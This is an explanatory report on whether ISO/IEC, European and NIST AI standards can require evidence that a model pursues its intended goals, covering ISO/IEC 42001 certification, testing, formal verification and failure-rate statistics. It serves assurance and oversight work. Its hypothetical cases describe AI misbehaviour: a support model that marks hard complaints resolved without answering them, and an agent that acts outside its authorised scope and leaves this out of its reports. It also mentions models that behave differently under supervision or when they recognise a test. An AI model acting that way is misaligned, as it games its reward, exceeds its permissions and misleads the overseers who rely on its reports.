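# Do AI standards require evidence that a model's goals are safe?

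## What a standard for alignment would have to contain

AI standards are published documents on how organisations should build, test and manage AI. Expert committees write most of them, under international, European or national standards bodies, and companies use them to show customers and regulators that they work in an accepted way. The number is growing quickly. In July 2026 the main international committee had 44 published AI standards and 48 in preparation, while its European counterpart had 18 published and 35 in preparation, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. The European Commission has also requested standards in ten areas, from risk management to cybersecurity, to support the EU's AI Act.

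These documents cover many properties of AI. Alignment researchers worry in particular about whether a model pursues the goals people meant it to have.

### Alignment assurance

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a synthesis that followed a conference of more than 100 participants, defines alignment as creating or modifying AI so that it meets intended behaviour, goals and values, and adds that current work tends to emphasise behaviour. Its glossary defines assurance as the process of determining whether a system performs as intended. This report combines the two definitions and uses "alignment assurance" to mean evidence that justifies confidence that a model pursues the goals its developers and users intend, including in situations that nobody tested.

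A model's goal here means the outcome its actions tend towards across many different situations. It need not involve feelings or a conscious plan. Testers cannot observe a goal directly, so they infer it from what the model does in a limited number of cases. Two models with different goals can behave identically in all of those cases.

A model can be accurate, robust, secure and fair and still pursue the wrong goal, because tests of those properties don't measure its goal. Accuracy is how often its outputs are correct, and robustness is whether its performance holds up when inputs are noisy or unusual. Security is resistance to attack and manipulation, and fairness is the absence of unjustified differences in how it treats groups of people. Suppose a company wants a model to solve customers' problems and rewards it whenever a customer marks a complaint as resolved. The model gives correct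 answers, copes with bad spelling, ignores attempts to trick it and serves every group of customers equally well, but it has learned to get complaints marked as resolved rather than to solve problems. During testing, only customers can mark a complaint, and the best way to get the mark is to solve the problem, so both goals lead to the same actions. When the company later lets the model mark complaints as resolved itself, it starts marking the difficult ones without answering them.

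A developer does not always need evidence about a model's goals. *Alignment Plausibility* (2026), a paper on AI in healthcare, distinguishes three claims a developer can make: that the model cannot cause harm, that external controls prevent it from doing so, or that people can trust it not to cause harm even where it could. A weak or tightly confined model may not need the third claim. That claim matters more as a model becomes more capable and has more freedom to act, because the case for release then rests more on propensity (what a model tends to do) than on capability (what it can do). Citing the International AI Safety Report, the paper also notes that the field is currently least equipped to make the argument from trust.

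### What a standard is

*Directives, Part 2* (ISO/IEC, 2021), the drafting rules of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines a standard as a consensus document, approved by a recognised body, that provides "rules, guidelines or characteristics for activities or their results". A standard is voluntary unless something else, such as a law or a contract, refers to it and makes it binding.

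The verbs in a standard determine what a developer must do. "Shall" marks a requirement, which anyone who claims conformity has to meet without deviation. "Should" marks a recommendation, which a developer can decline and still claim conformity. For example, "the developer should record every failed test" creates no duty to record them. The drafting rules also separate normative text, which contains the provisions, from informative text, which helps readers understand or use them. Recommendations count as provisions, so a normative clause that uses only "should" obliges nobody. Requirements can also appear in a Technical Specification, but ISO and IEC publish one when, for instance, consensus is in doubt or the subject is still developing. A Technical Report can contain neither requirements nor recommendations.

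A standard can apply to an organisation, a product or a test method. ISO 9001, the best-known quality management standard, applies to organisations. A factory with an ISO 9001 certificate has satisfied an auditor that it defines its processes, checks its work and corrects its mistakes. A product standard for ladders sets a load that a ladder must bear. The factory's certificate does not show whether a given ladder will hold 150 kilograms, and a badly run factory may still make one that does. ISO and IEC do not allow their committees to make a product's conformity depend on a quality management standard. A test-method standard specifies how to apply the load, at what point on the ladder and for how long, so that two laboratories get the same result, but it need not set the load that counts as a pass.

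ISO and IEC want requirements to concern performance where possible. In their example, a committee should set criteria for a table's stability and strength instead of requiring four wooden legs. They also tell committees to leave out most manufacturing requirements and test the final product instead, though they allow exceptions such as pressure vessels, where someone may have to inspect the manufacturing process. By contrast, Pouget and Zuhdi (2024) found in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* that many AI standards focused on governance processes, transparency and human control and remained vague on technical specifications. Their account dates from March 2024, and the committees have published a good deal since.

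### The three bodies

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 is the international committee on AI. It is subcommittee 42 of ISO and IEC's joint committee on information technology. According to ISO, it was created in 2017 and its secretariat is the American National Standards Institute. Its members are national standards bodies. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) lists officers from the United States, Canada, Ireland, Japan and China, among others, and more than 80 liaisons with other committees and organisations. SC 42 has published documents on terminology, data quality, robustness, transparency and management systems, all of which are voluntary.

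CEN and CENELEC, two of the recognised European standards organisations, set up their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. CEN's members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries, according to iTeh Standards' *CEN/CLC/JTC 21/WG 2*, a catalogue page, and experts apply to join JTC 21 through their national body. The committee adopts international standards and also writes its own to meet European needs and support EU legislation, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* page. European Commission officials attend its meetings but do not draft standards. JTC 21's standards are voluntary, but a product that complies with one listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to conform with the law.

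The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is an agency of the US Department of Commerce. Its staff write its documents, usually with public consultation. Its main document on AI is the AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, and it has since added guidance on evaluation. NIST does not regulate companies, so developers must follow the framework only if a law or contract requires it.

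### Five questions

Whether a document from any of these bodies could support a judgment about a model's goals depends on the answers to five questions.

1. Does it cover the model itself?
2. Does it name unsafe goals as a hazard?
3. Does it prescribe a method of evidence?
4. Does it set a level that the results must meet?
5. Does it require an outside check?

A standard for alignment would first have to define what it covers, because a model is different from the products built on it. A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of tasks, and developers can build it into many products. An AI system is the product people use, which may combine such a model with an interface, filters and other software. *AI Safety* (2026) separates model-level alignment failures, which concern how a model interprets and pursues a goal, from system-level failures, which are weaknesses in the software,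 permissions and oversight through which the model acts. An assessor who looks only at the system can miss a failure in the model. If a filter blocks the harmful action in one product, that product passes, but another company can use the same model without the filter. *AI Safety* treats the boundary between model and system as relative, since the object being assessed may be a bare model or an agent with its own guardrails. A standard therefore has to specify which of these it covers.

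A standard for alignment would have to name unintended goals as a hazard, because risk assessment starts from a list of hazards. Pouget and Zuhdi describe how assessors in established industries identify a product's hazards and then rate each one by severity and likelihood. A hazard missing from the list gets no rating and no countermeasure. If a standard only requires developers to identify "risks", a developer can list privacy, bias and factual errors, address each carefully, and conform fully without considering whether the model's goals differ from the intended ones. A more cautious developer might add goals to the list, but both could equally claim conformity.

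Even when a standard lists the hazard, results mean little if each developer chooses its own way of looking for it. Song and colleagues point out that evaluations of AI systems' values can give very different results depending on simple aspects of experimental design. Rules for mature products leave less room for choice. Pouget and Zuhdi cite European specifications for medical tests that diagnose conditions such as HIV, which set the number of experiments, who should administer the test, what to record and the thresholds for acceptance. The ISO/IEC drafting rules allow committees to include only requirements that someone can verify. Committees may not specify a product's reliability if no known test method can verify the claim in a reasonably short time, and a manufacturer's guarantee cannot replace such a test. By the same reasoning, a committee could not write "the model shall have safe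 goals" unless it knew of a way to check.

Some safety engineers would resist turning evidence about alignment into a fixed list of tests. They work with safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes safety cases as dynamic documents and objects to a proposal to turn them into hard standards. It also criticises a framework in which evidence directly supports the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument to connect the two. This criticism seems right, since a count of failures needs interpretation. But a standard could still prescribe a method of evidence by requiring a developer to make the argument and listing the objections it has to answer, without dictating what the argument contains.

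A result also supports a decision only if someone has decided beforehand how good it must be. Risk acceptance criteria are the levels of risk that a developer or regulator decides in advance to accept. Pouget and Zuhdi found that ISO/IEC 23894, the international standard on AI risk management, and NIST's framework both call for such criteria but give no meaningful guidance on how to determine them. A developer can therefore choose a lenient level. For products in general, ISO and IEC rule out phrases such as "sufficiently strong" because they are subjective. When a complex item has too many characteristics to specify, they let committees ask for a list of performance data instead, but this exception does not apply to health and safety requirements.

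The last question arises because a developer has a commercial interest in passing its own tests. ISO and IEC distinguish assessment by the supplier, by the customer and by an independent body, and their "neutrality principle" requires committees to write requirements that any of the three could assess. An ISO or IEC product standard therefore cannot itself demand an outside assessor. That demand has to come from a separate document, a law or a contract. The usefulness of an outside check also depends on the requirement being checked. If an auditor confirms only that a developer followed its own procedure, the audit provides very little information about the model.

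### A hypothetical release decision

A hypothetical developer tests a new general-purpose model as an agent, meaning that the model plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little human oversight. In each of 200 runs, the developer sets a task and an authorised scope, such as the files, accounts and machines the model may use. The model stays within the scope in 196 runs. In the other 4, or 2 per cent, it acts outside the scope and omits this from its report. The developer retrains the model, finds no such cases in 200 new runs, and now wants to release it.

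An accuracy score might miss the problem here, because the model could have completed the task in all 200 of the original runs. The 4 runs look like evidence about goals because the model left the extra step out of its reports. An agent pursuing something other than the assigned task may have a reason to omit that step, while an agent that strays by mistake has none. But the model might also just write incomplete summaries, and the count alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

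Finding zero violations after retraining is just as hard to interpret. Retraining may have changed the model's aim, or it may have taught the model to avoid these violations in these tasks without changing its aim. The true rate may also be low but not zero, and some models can recognise a test and behave differently outside it. Release may be reasonable if the aim has changed, but if only the visible behaviour has changed, the developer has lost its one warning sign and is about to release the model to people who will use it for untested tasks.

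Before release, the developer has to decide whether to keep a record of the 4 runs, look for their cause, test the retrained model on tasks not used in the retraining, tell customers or a regulator, and let anyone outside the company examine the model. Unless a standard, law or contract requires these steps, the developer can skip any or all of them and still release the model.

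## ISO/IEC 42001: certifying the developer's management system

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI. ISO describes it as the first international standard for AI management systems. It applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI-based products, from sole traders to frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. India's national edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), reproduces the international text without changes.

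In the standard, "AI objectives" are results that an organisation sets for itself, such as fairness, privacy or safety. They are easy to confuse with a model's goals, because a note in the standard gives "goal" as another word for objective. A developer can document, monitor and update its AI objectives and still know very little about what its model has learned to pursue.

### What the organisation has to produce

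Clauses 4 to 10 contain the main requirements. Their structure is common to ISO's management system standards, including ISO 9001 and the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001, so a company can run one system for all of them. An auditor who worked through the clauses in order would ask for these records:

| Clause | What the organisation has to do | Main records |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Determine its role, the issues and parties that matter, and which activities the system covers | Scope of the management system |
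| 5. Leadership | Set an AI policy and assign responsibilities | AI policy |
| 6. Planning | Set risk criteria and AI objectives; define how it will assess risks, treat them and assess impacts | Risk processes, statement of applicability, risk treatment plan, AI objectives |
| 7. Support | Provide resources and competent staff; control its documents | Evidence of competence |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the risk assessments, risk treatments and impact assessments | Results of each |
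| 9. Performance evaluation | Measure results, audit itself and hold management reviews | Results of measurements, internal audits and reviews |
| 10. Improvement | Correct nonconformities and improve the system | Nonconformities, actions taken and their results |

The risk assessment in clause 6 matters most for alignment. The organisation first sets criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. It then identifies risks and estimates their consequences for itself, individuals and societies. It also estimates their likelihood where applicable, and compares the results with its criteria. Repeated assessments must be able to produce consistent, valid and comparable results. This requirement applies only within each organisation, so two developers can use different criteria and reach different verdicts on the same model.

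A separate impact assessment covers how a system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect people and societies. Because misuse is something a person does, an agent that leaves its authorised scope during an ordinary task would have to be assessed as a consequence of deployment, and only if someone at the developer thought of it. Clause 4 requires every organisation to determine whether climate change is a relevant issue, but no clause mentions the possibility that a model pursues unintended goals.

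Annex C, which is informative (non-binding), offers some help with identifying risks. It lists seven sources of risk, including complex environments, lack of transparency, hardware faults and the level of automation. Its entry on machine learning concerns the quality and collection of data. The annex does not name unintended goals, though a developer might think of them while reading the entry on immature technology, which mentions unknown factors. The annex states that its list is not exhaustive.

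Once the organisation has assessed its risks, it chooses controls, which are measures that maintain or change a risk. Annex A lists 38 of them under nine headings, from AI policy to customer relationships. The organisation need not use them all and can design its own. It must check its choices against Annex A to make sure it has not left out a necessary control, then write a statement of applicability that records the controls it needs and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. It may exclude a control if, for example, the risk assessment found it unnecessary. If the assessment misses a hazard, the organisation can therefore exclude the control that might have caught it, and the statement will still be complete and consistent.

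### The controls nearest to a model's behaviour

Annex A's controls on the life cycle of an AI system come closest to addressing what a model does. A developer that adopts them must specify requirements for a new system or a material enhancement. It must define verification and validation measures, which check that the system meets its specification and suits its intended use, and set criteria for using them. It must write a deployment plan and ensure that "appropriate requirements" are met before deployment. It must also define what the system needs for continuing operation after deployment, which should include monitoring.

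Annex B of the Bureau of Indian Standards edition gives guidance on each control. For verification and validation, it suggests choosing test methods, release criteria, and test data that represent the intended domain of use. It also suggests a plan to evaluate the whole system and its components for risks to people. A developer could use this plan to test a model separately from the product built on it, although the standard usually deals with systems. NIST has matched the verification and validation control to its own framework's provision on testing and incident identification.

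The developer chooses the test, the metric and the pass level at every step. In an example from the guidance on monitoring, an organisation decides that the F1 score suits its purpose and sets the value its system should reach. (F1 measures a classifier's accuracy, accounting for both false alarms and missed cases.) The guidance lists classification, regression, ranking, clustering and dimensionality reduction as tasks that determine performance criteria. These are statistical tasks, and the guidance has no comparable example for an agent that takes many steps on its own.

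Two developers could test whether the same agent stays within its authorised scope and find that it does so in 98 per cent of runs. If one set its release criterion at 95 per cent and the other at 99.5 per cent, the agent would pass at the first company and fail at the second, and both companies could conform to the standard. A third company that never tested for this could also conform. After the failure, the second company could reconsider its 99.5 per cent criterion. Where a system cannot meet its criteria, Annex B recommends that the organisation reconsider or manage the deficiencies, which can include reconsidering the intended use and the performance requirements.

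Annex B is normative, but it consists almost entirely of recommendations. An organisation must consider the guidance but does not have to justify leaving any of it out. *Implementation of 42001*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh, notes that the life cycle controls place requirements on the process but leave many details undefined, and that standards become more prescriptive as their domain becomes more specialised. This is a fair explanation for the missing detail, because the standard has to suit a hospital buying software as well as a company training a frontier model. A developer therefore has to look elsewhere for a test of its model's goals.

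### What a certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to audit itself at planned intervals, but outside certification is optional. An organisation that wants a certificate hires a certification body to compare its management system with the standard. *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification* (ISO/IEC 42006, 2025) sets requirements for these bodies in addition to the general ones in ISO/IEC 17021-1. Accreditation bodies can use ISO/IEC 42006 to assess certification bodies.

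Strict independence rules prohibit a certification body from advising its client on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also cannot outsource the certification work or carry out the client's internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection". Each auditor needs at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, at least one year of AI-related work, and 24 hours of training that includes audits of AI management systems. A team leader normally needs experience from three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but three information security audits are enough during a transition period that can run into 2027.

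The audit team as a whole must know all the controls in Annex A and understand subjects such as machine learning, risk assessment, data quality and bias. The list of required subjects does not include methods for detecting unintended goals. The certification body must also set criteria for the technical area it is auditing, and it may include such methods there but does not have to.

A developer can withhold records from its auditors if the certification body decides that it can audit the management system adequately without them. Before the audit, the body asks the developer which records it cannot show, such as source code, raw data or information about how well its controls work. If the body decides that it needs them, the audit cannot take place until the developer arranges access. The developer could withhold the transcripts of an agent's test runs, for example, if the body accepted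 that a summary was enough.

Auditors assess the management system. They can confirm, without running the model themselves, that a developer wrote down a test and a pass level, ran the test and kept the results. *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, from the AIQI Consortium, an industry consortium, explains that the certified "organisation" can be a single department. It adds that a new company may be able to obtain a certificate before it is fully operational, if its procedures and governance are in place. A certificate alone therefore does not show that the company's largest model falls within its scope, or even that the company has released a model.

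According to ISO/IEC, the certificate must identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on. It must also state that it does not authorise labelling products, processes or services, so a developer cannot use it to label a model as certified. Products are certified under a different kind of scheme, which may use the management system certificate to avoid duplicate tests. After the first certification, the certification body conducts surveillance audits and later re-certifies the organisation, and it can suspend, withdraw or narrow the certificate.

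Even if a certificate named a model in its scope, a customer would learn only that the management system covers the work on that model, not the tests, pass levels or results. The statement of applicability contains more, but only a list of controls with reasons, and the organisation only has to make its controls available to outsiders "as appropriate". A customer who wants to know whether a developer looks for unintended goals has to ask for the risk assessment and the release criteria, and the developer can refuse.

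### The 4 runs in 200

The agent in the hypothetical case left its authorised scope without reporting it in 4 of 200 runs before retraining and in none of 200 runs afterwards. Suppose the developer holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and has adopted all the life cycle controls.

Retraining is probably a significant change, in which case clause 8 requires new risk and impact assessments, with records of both. If the developer treats the behaviour as a risk, it must compare that risk with its own criteria. The retraining then counts as a risk treatment, and the developer must verify that it worked. Designated managers must approve the treatment plan and accept the remaining risk. A developer that followed these steps would have records of how it assessed the risk and who accepted it.

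Whether the 4 runs are a nonconformity depends mostly on what the developer wrote down beforehand. The standard defines a nonconformity as the non-fulfilment of a requirement, and a requirement as a need or expectation that is "stated, generally implied or obligatory". If the specification requires the agent to stay within its scope in every run, the 4 runs breach a stated requirement. If it requires this in only 95 per cent of runs, the agent passed. If it has no such requirement, an auditor could argue that everyone expects an agent to respect its limits and report honestly. The developer could reply that common practice does not yet set an acceptable rate, or that a failed test before release shows that its verification process worked as planned.

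The classification matters because a nonconformity triggers clause 10.2, which contains the standard's most useful requirement for this case. The organisation must determine the causes, check whether similar problems exist or could occur, and review whether its corrective action was effective. The developer would therefore have to investigate why the agent left the extra step out of its reports. But the clause does not specify how deep the investigation must go, and it requires only corrective action appropriate to the effects of the nonconformity. These 4 runs happened in tests and harmed nobody, so an auditor could well accept retraining, a plausible account of the cause and 200 clean runs.

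Clause 9.1 requires the developer to choose methods of measurement that "ensure valid results", so a demanding auditor could reasonably ask why 200 runs were enough. A model that still left its scope in 1 run out of 100 would produce 200 clean runs about 13 per cent of the time, even if the runs were independent and the test tasks represented real use perfectly. If the tasks resembled those used in retraining, the clean result would be even weaker evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. But no clause sets a number of runs or requires test tasks that the developer kept out of the retraining. The AIQI Consortium notes that no widely adopted standard fully addresses whether a model's performance stays consistent when a developer retrains it.

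Releasing the retrained model would be a nonconformity if the developer skipped a required assessment or approval, or broke its own release criteria. Otherwise, management can decide to release it, and the developer must document that decision. The same applies to the original model, with its 2 per cent rate, if the criteria allow that rate and the designated managers accept the risk.

The developer would have to keep evidence of its test results, but not necessarily the full logs of the 4 runs, because the control on event logs requires logging only while a system is in use. It would also need a plan for telling users about incidents, but it writes that plan itself and could decide that a pre-release test result is not an incident. No clause requires it to let an outsider test the model.

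### The case for a management system

There is still a good case for management system standards. They can apply now, without waiting for the agreed test that a product standard for a model's goals would need, and they can cover models that did not exist when the committee wrote them. ISO emphasises systematically identifying, evaluating and mitigating risks over the life cycle. Without such a system, a worrying test result may go no further than the engineer who found it. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an identified risk needs an assessment, a treatment plan and a manager's acceptance, and top management has to review trends in nonconformities and audit results. The Annex A controls include a process for reporting concerns, and the guidance recommends confidentiality or anonymity for staff who use it, and protection from reprisals.

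An organisation can also write alignment tests into its own criteria. In Annex B's example, an organisation that adopts fairness as an objective should build it into the system's requirements, data, training and verification. A developer could do the same with the objective that an agent stays within its authorised scope and reports every action. It could require tests on tasks not used in training, and require the test team to look for evidence that the model has merely learned which violations to avoid. If the developer ignored these criteria, auditors could record a nonconformity, and the developer could eventually lose its certificate. This would make a voluntary commitment harder to abandon quietly, although the developer could still change the criteria through a planned revision.

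All of this depends on the developer's choice. A competitor that never considers its model's goals can earn the same certificate, and a customer comparing the two certificates may see no difference. Adopting a control also does not guarantee that it works. A note in the Bureau of Indian Standards text says that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect". ISO's summary mentions "ensuring ethical deployment", which is more than the requirements justify. The requirements do support the more modest claim in the standard's introduction that an organisation which conforms can generate evidence of its responsibility and accountability.

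### Adoption in Europe

CEN approved the standard without modification on 13 March 2026 as EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026, according to the European edition of ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023). The national standards bodies in CEN and CENELEC had until September 2026 to make it a national standard and withdraw any conflicting standards.

European adoption does not by itself make a standard a route to compliance with EU law. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which covers the work of JTC 21, reported in February that ISO/IEC 42001 "is not intended to be harmonised under the AI Act". It identified EN 18286, a separate quality management standard, as the candidate for harmonisation. Members of a JTC 21 task group review the newsletter, but it does not represent the committee's official position. According to the AIQI Consortium, ISO/IEC 42001 focuses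 on an organisation's practices, while the AI Act targets the development and deployment of individual AI systems. A developer certified under the European edition would therefore still need other evidence that a particular system meets the Act's requirements.

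## ISO/IEC technical standards: vocabulary, testing, robustness and control

A developer that wants to test its model as well as manage its own work can use SC 42's technical documents, which cover vocabulary, quality, testing, robustness and human control. The table lists each document's type and the latest stage found in standards bodies' records.

| Document | Subject | Type | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
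| ISO/IEC 22989 | Vocabulary | International Standard | Published 2022; amendment on generative AI in draft |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Risk management guidance | International Standard | Published 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 25059 | Quality model | International Standard | Published 2023 |
| ISO/IEC TS 25058 | Evaluating quality | Technical Specification | Published 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 | Overview of robustness techniques | Technical Report | Published 2021 |
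| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Formal methods for robustness | International Standard | Published 2023 |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Controllability | Technical Specification | Published 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Overview of AI testing | Technical Specification | Published 2025 |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-7 | Red teaming | Technical Specification | Approved work item |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 | Testing generative text systems | Technical Specification | Approved work item; working group draft exists |
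| ISO/IEC TS 25568 | Risks of generative AI | Technical Specification | Committee draft |
| ISO/IEC 26200 | Evaluating large language models | International Standard | Preliminary work item |

### Goals and deception

SC 42's vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, takes goals as given. It describes an agent as something that senses its environment and acts on it to achieve goals. ISO/IEC's *Methodology for the use of formal methods* (2023), part of the series on neural networks, repeats this description and adds that a network can achieve its goal only if it receives appropriate inputs. This covers a network's failure to achieve its goal, but not whether the goal is the right one. A draft amendment to the vocabulary will add terms for generative AI. The enquiry stage, when national bodies vote and comment, has closed, and the catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology*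 (2025) gives March 2027 as the publication date.

The quality model, ISO/IEC 25059, divides an AI system's quality into characteristics that developers can evaluate separately. Robustness, for example, is part of reliability, and a user's ability to control the system is part of usability. A companion specification, ISO/IEC TS 25058, guides developers through an evaluation. The AI Standards Hub, a British catalogue of standards, lists what appears to be this specification and says it gives no exact metrics or thresholds because these vary with the nature of each system. Developers can add their own metrics. Trenta's *AI Evaluation and ISO Standards* builds on earlier papers that show how to describe new measures in the format of this series of standards. One such measure could be the share of runs in which an agent leaves its authorised scope, but the developer would still have to decide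 what share is acceptable.

The clearest mention of unsafe goals is in the unfinished project on generative AI. China's national standards body proposed it in 2024, partly because ISO/IEC 23894 lists no sources of risk specific to generative AI. The outline attached to the proposal, ISO's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024), warns that accidental misalignment or badly specified goals can prevent a model from operating as intended. It also includes the objective "Avoid uncontrollable model autonomy", with two examples. One is "deceptive reward hacking", in which a model learns to act differently under human supervision to get higher rewards. The other is auto-induced distributional shift, in which a model changes the inputs it will receive later and uses this ability for undesirable purposes.

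ISO's outline traces the deception to reinforcement learning with human feedback, the stage of development that trains a model on people's judgments of its outputs. It lists this training as a new source of risk because the model can manipulate the reward. The developers of foundation models (general-purpose models that others adapt) are among those responsible for addressing this risk.

The outline does not yet include instructions for those developers. It has headings for the consequences and likelihood of each risk, risk treatment and controls, but no text under them. It also treats test data and the way developers run tests as the same source of risk as in conventional AI. This seems wrong given its own warning, because if a model behaves differently under supervision, a supervised test can be misleading even when the data are good and the testers make no mistakes. The drafters may have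 since dealt with both problems. The German standards body DIN now lists ISO/IEC's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* as a committee draft, a later stage than the outline.

### Testing AI systems and language models

ISO/IEC's *Overview of testing AI systems* (2025), part of the 42119 series, provides requirements and guidance for applying ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, an existing series on software testing, to AI. It applies to systems and their components, so it can cover a model as well as the product built on it. Testers choose tests based on a system's risks, so here too, a hazard missing from the list of risks gets no test.

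Two further parts should be more useful for general-purpose models. ISO/IEC's *Red teaming* will give guidance on planning and carrying out red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. This will include identifying risks, objectives and "attack vectors", the routes by which an attacker could cause harm. An agent with an unintended goal could cause harm without an attacker, but a red team could still look for situations in which the agent acts outside its scope.

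ISO/IEC's *Quality assessment of prompt-based text-to-text systems that utilize generative AI* will contain requirements as well as guidance. Its scope treats safety as part of quality and covers methods for analysing and interpreting results. A section on interpretation could help the developer of the hypothetical agent decide whether its 4 unreported violations were mistakes or signs of a different goal. Neither this scope nor that of the published overview mentions alignment, deception or loss of control.

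SC 42 has also considered a standard specifically for large language models, the models behind most chatbots and agents. ISO/IEC's *Standard Framework for Evaluation, Ethical Use, and Interoperability of Large Language Models* would define test methods, performance criteria and protocols for managing risk. But the proposed scope focuses on open, general-purpose models and excludes proprietary ones, such as the closed models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell. The project also seems to have moved back to an earlier stage, from new project proposal in December 2025 to preliminary work item by late January 2026.

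### Proving that an output stays the same

SC 42's robustness series has the most precise methods of the group. Statistical methods test a sample of inputs to estimate how often a network fails. Formal methods prove mathematically that a network has a property for every input in a defined set, including untested inputs.

To attempt a formal proof, the developer describes the network as a mathematical function, writes the requirement as a mathematical statement, and then runs a program that checks the statement. According to ISO/IEC, the result can be a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive answer.

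A hypothetical network with one input can produce all three. The input x is the change in an image's brightness, and r equals x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. The network gives "car" a score of 3 + r and "airplane" a score of 1 + 2r, then outputs the label with the higher score. The original image, with x = 0, is a car.

- **Changes of up to 0.5 in either direction.** "Car" scores at least 3 and "airplane" at most 2, which proves that the label never changes.
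- **Changes of up to 1.5.** "Car" scores between 3 and 4.5 and "airplane" between 1 and 4. These ranges overlap, so comparing them is inconclusive. A more exact method subtracts one score from the other and finds that "car" leads by 2 − r, which is at least 0.5. This again proves that the label never changes.
- **Changes of up to 3.** At x = 2.5, "car" scores 5.5 and "airplane" 6. This is a counterexample.

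Real networks have far more inputs, and a developer often has to choose between a fast method that may be inconclusive and an exact one that may take too long. Proofs also tend to be local, meaning they start from one example. A developer might prove that a network labels a particular image as a car at any rotation within 5 degrees, but the proof would not cover other images. Global proofs cover all possible inputs. They are easier to specify when each input has a clear meaning, as in a system that prevents aircraft collisions.

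ISO/IEC 24029-2 describes four properties that a developer can check:

| Property | Question | What the developer specifies |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Does the output stay the same when the inputs change? | The set of inputs, the possible outputs and the expected stability |
| Sensitivity | How much does the output vary? | The set of inputs and the acceptable variation |
| Relevance | Which inputs influence the output most? | The set of inputs and the expected ranking, or a way of judging it |
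| Reachability | Can an agent get into certain states? | The starting states, the states to reach or avoid, and a model of the environment |

Relevance comes close to a question about goals because it concerns whether a network performs well for the right reasons. In ISO/IEC's example, a developer checks whether a network uses the wheels to identify a vehicle. The standard acknowledges that experts may differ about such results and suggests they could settle disagreements by voting. But knowing which inputs influenced an answer does not show what outcome a model is trying to bring about, since an agent could attend to the right files and still misuse them.

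Reachability is more promising for the hypothetical agent, since a developer could define "the agent has changed a file outside its scope" as a state to avoid. In a deterministic environment, where each action has one possible result, a formal method could check whether the agent can ever reach that state. In a random environment, it could calculate the probability of reaching it. The developer would first need a model of how every action changes the environment. This is feasible for two aircraft, whose positions and speeds follow known equations. It may also be feasible for a small simulated computer, but not for the internet, where the agent deals with other people and their software.

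The design of current language models makes proofs harder still. Most are transformers, networks that process each part of an input by weighing its relationship to the other parts. ISO/IEC calls the layers that do this weighing the most challenging part of a transformer to verify. Researchers have broken these layers into simpler operations to prove some robustness properties. According to the standard, formal methods apply to all types of neural network but have problems with scale. No method in the standard would let a developer prove that a frontier model never leaves its scope on the open internet.

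### Estimating a failure rate

Statistical testing needs only a population of tasks to sample from, a rule for deciding which runs count as failures, a number of runs and a confidence level. It does not require a mathematical description of the network. The hypothetical developer has most of what it needs. It can define a failure as an action outside the authorised scope, though it has to check the computer's logs to find such actions because the agent left them out of its own reports.

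The figures below are this report's own arithmetic and assume that the runs are independent. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

With n = 200, p is about 1.5 per cent, so the developer's 200 clean runs rule out only violation rates above that, at this level of confidence. A service that handled 10,000 tasks a day could still have about 150 violations a day. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, or one violation a day, the developer needs about 30,000 runs without a failure, or about 47,000 runs if one of them fails.

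The same arithmetic applies to the retraining. The 4 failures in the first 200 runs are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5 to 5 per cent. If retraining had changed nothing and the 4 failures had fallen at random among all 400 runs, there would be about a 6 per cent chance of all 4 landing in the first 200. The retraining probably helped, but the evidence is weaker than the drop from 2 per cent to zero suggests.

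A developer could run many more tests. At ten minutes each, 30,000 runs would take 5,000 hours on one machine, or about two days on 100 machines. Making the tests represent real use is much harder, and the bounds hold only if the test runs come from the same conditions as deployment. Suppose that the tests omit a kind of task that makes up 1 per cent of real use, and that the agent leaves its scope in half of those tasks. Its true failure rate would be at least 1 in 200, which is 50 times the rate the developer thought it had ruled out, and more runs of the same tests would not reveal this. The bounds can also fail when the test tasks are identical to real ones, if the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them (discussed in a later section).

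### Why "safe goals" has no specification yet

Both kinds of method need a defined set of situations and a rule for judging what the model does in them, and the claim that a model has safe goals includes neither.

ISO/IEC 24029-2 requires a developer to describe the possible inputs by clearly defined attributes, and gives maximum sentence length as an example. A length limit would make a language model's possible inputs finite, but it would not separate the situations in which a goal matters from those in which it doesn't. For instance, an agent might behave differently only when it has access to money or when it expects to be shut down. A developer can specify these two conditions because someone has thought of them, but the relevant situations also include ones that nobody has thought of.

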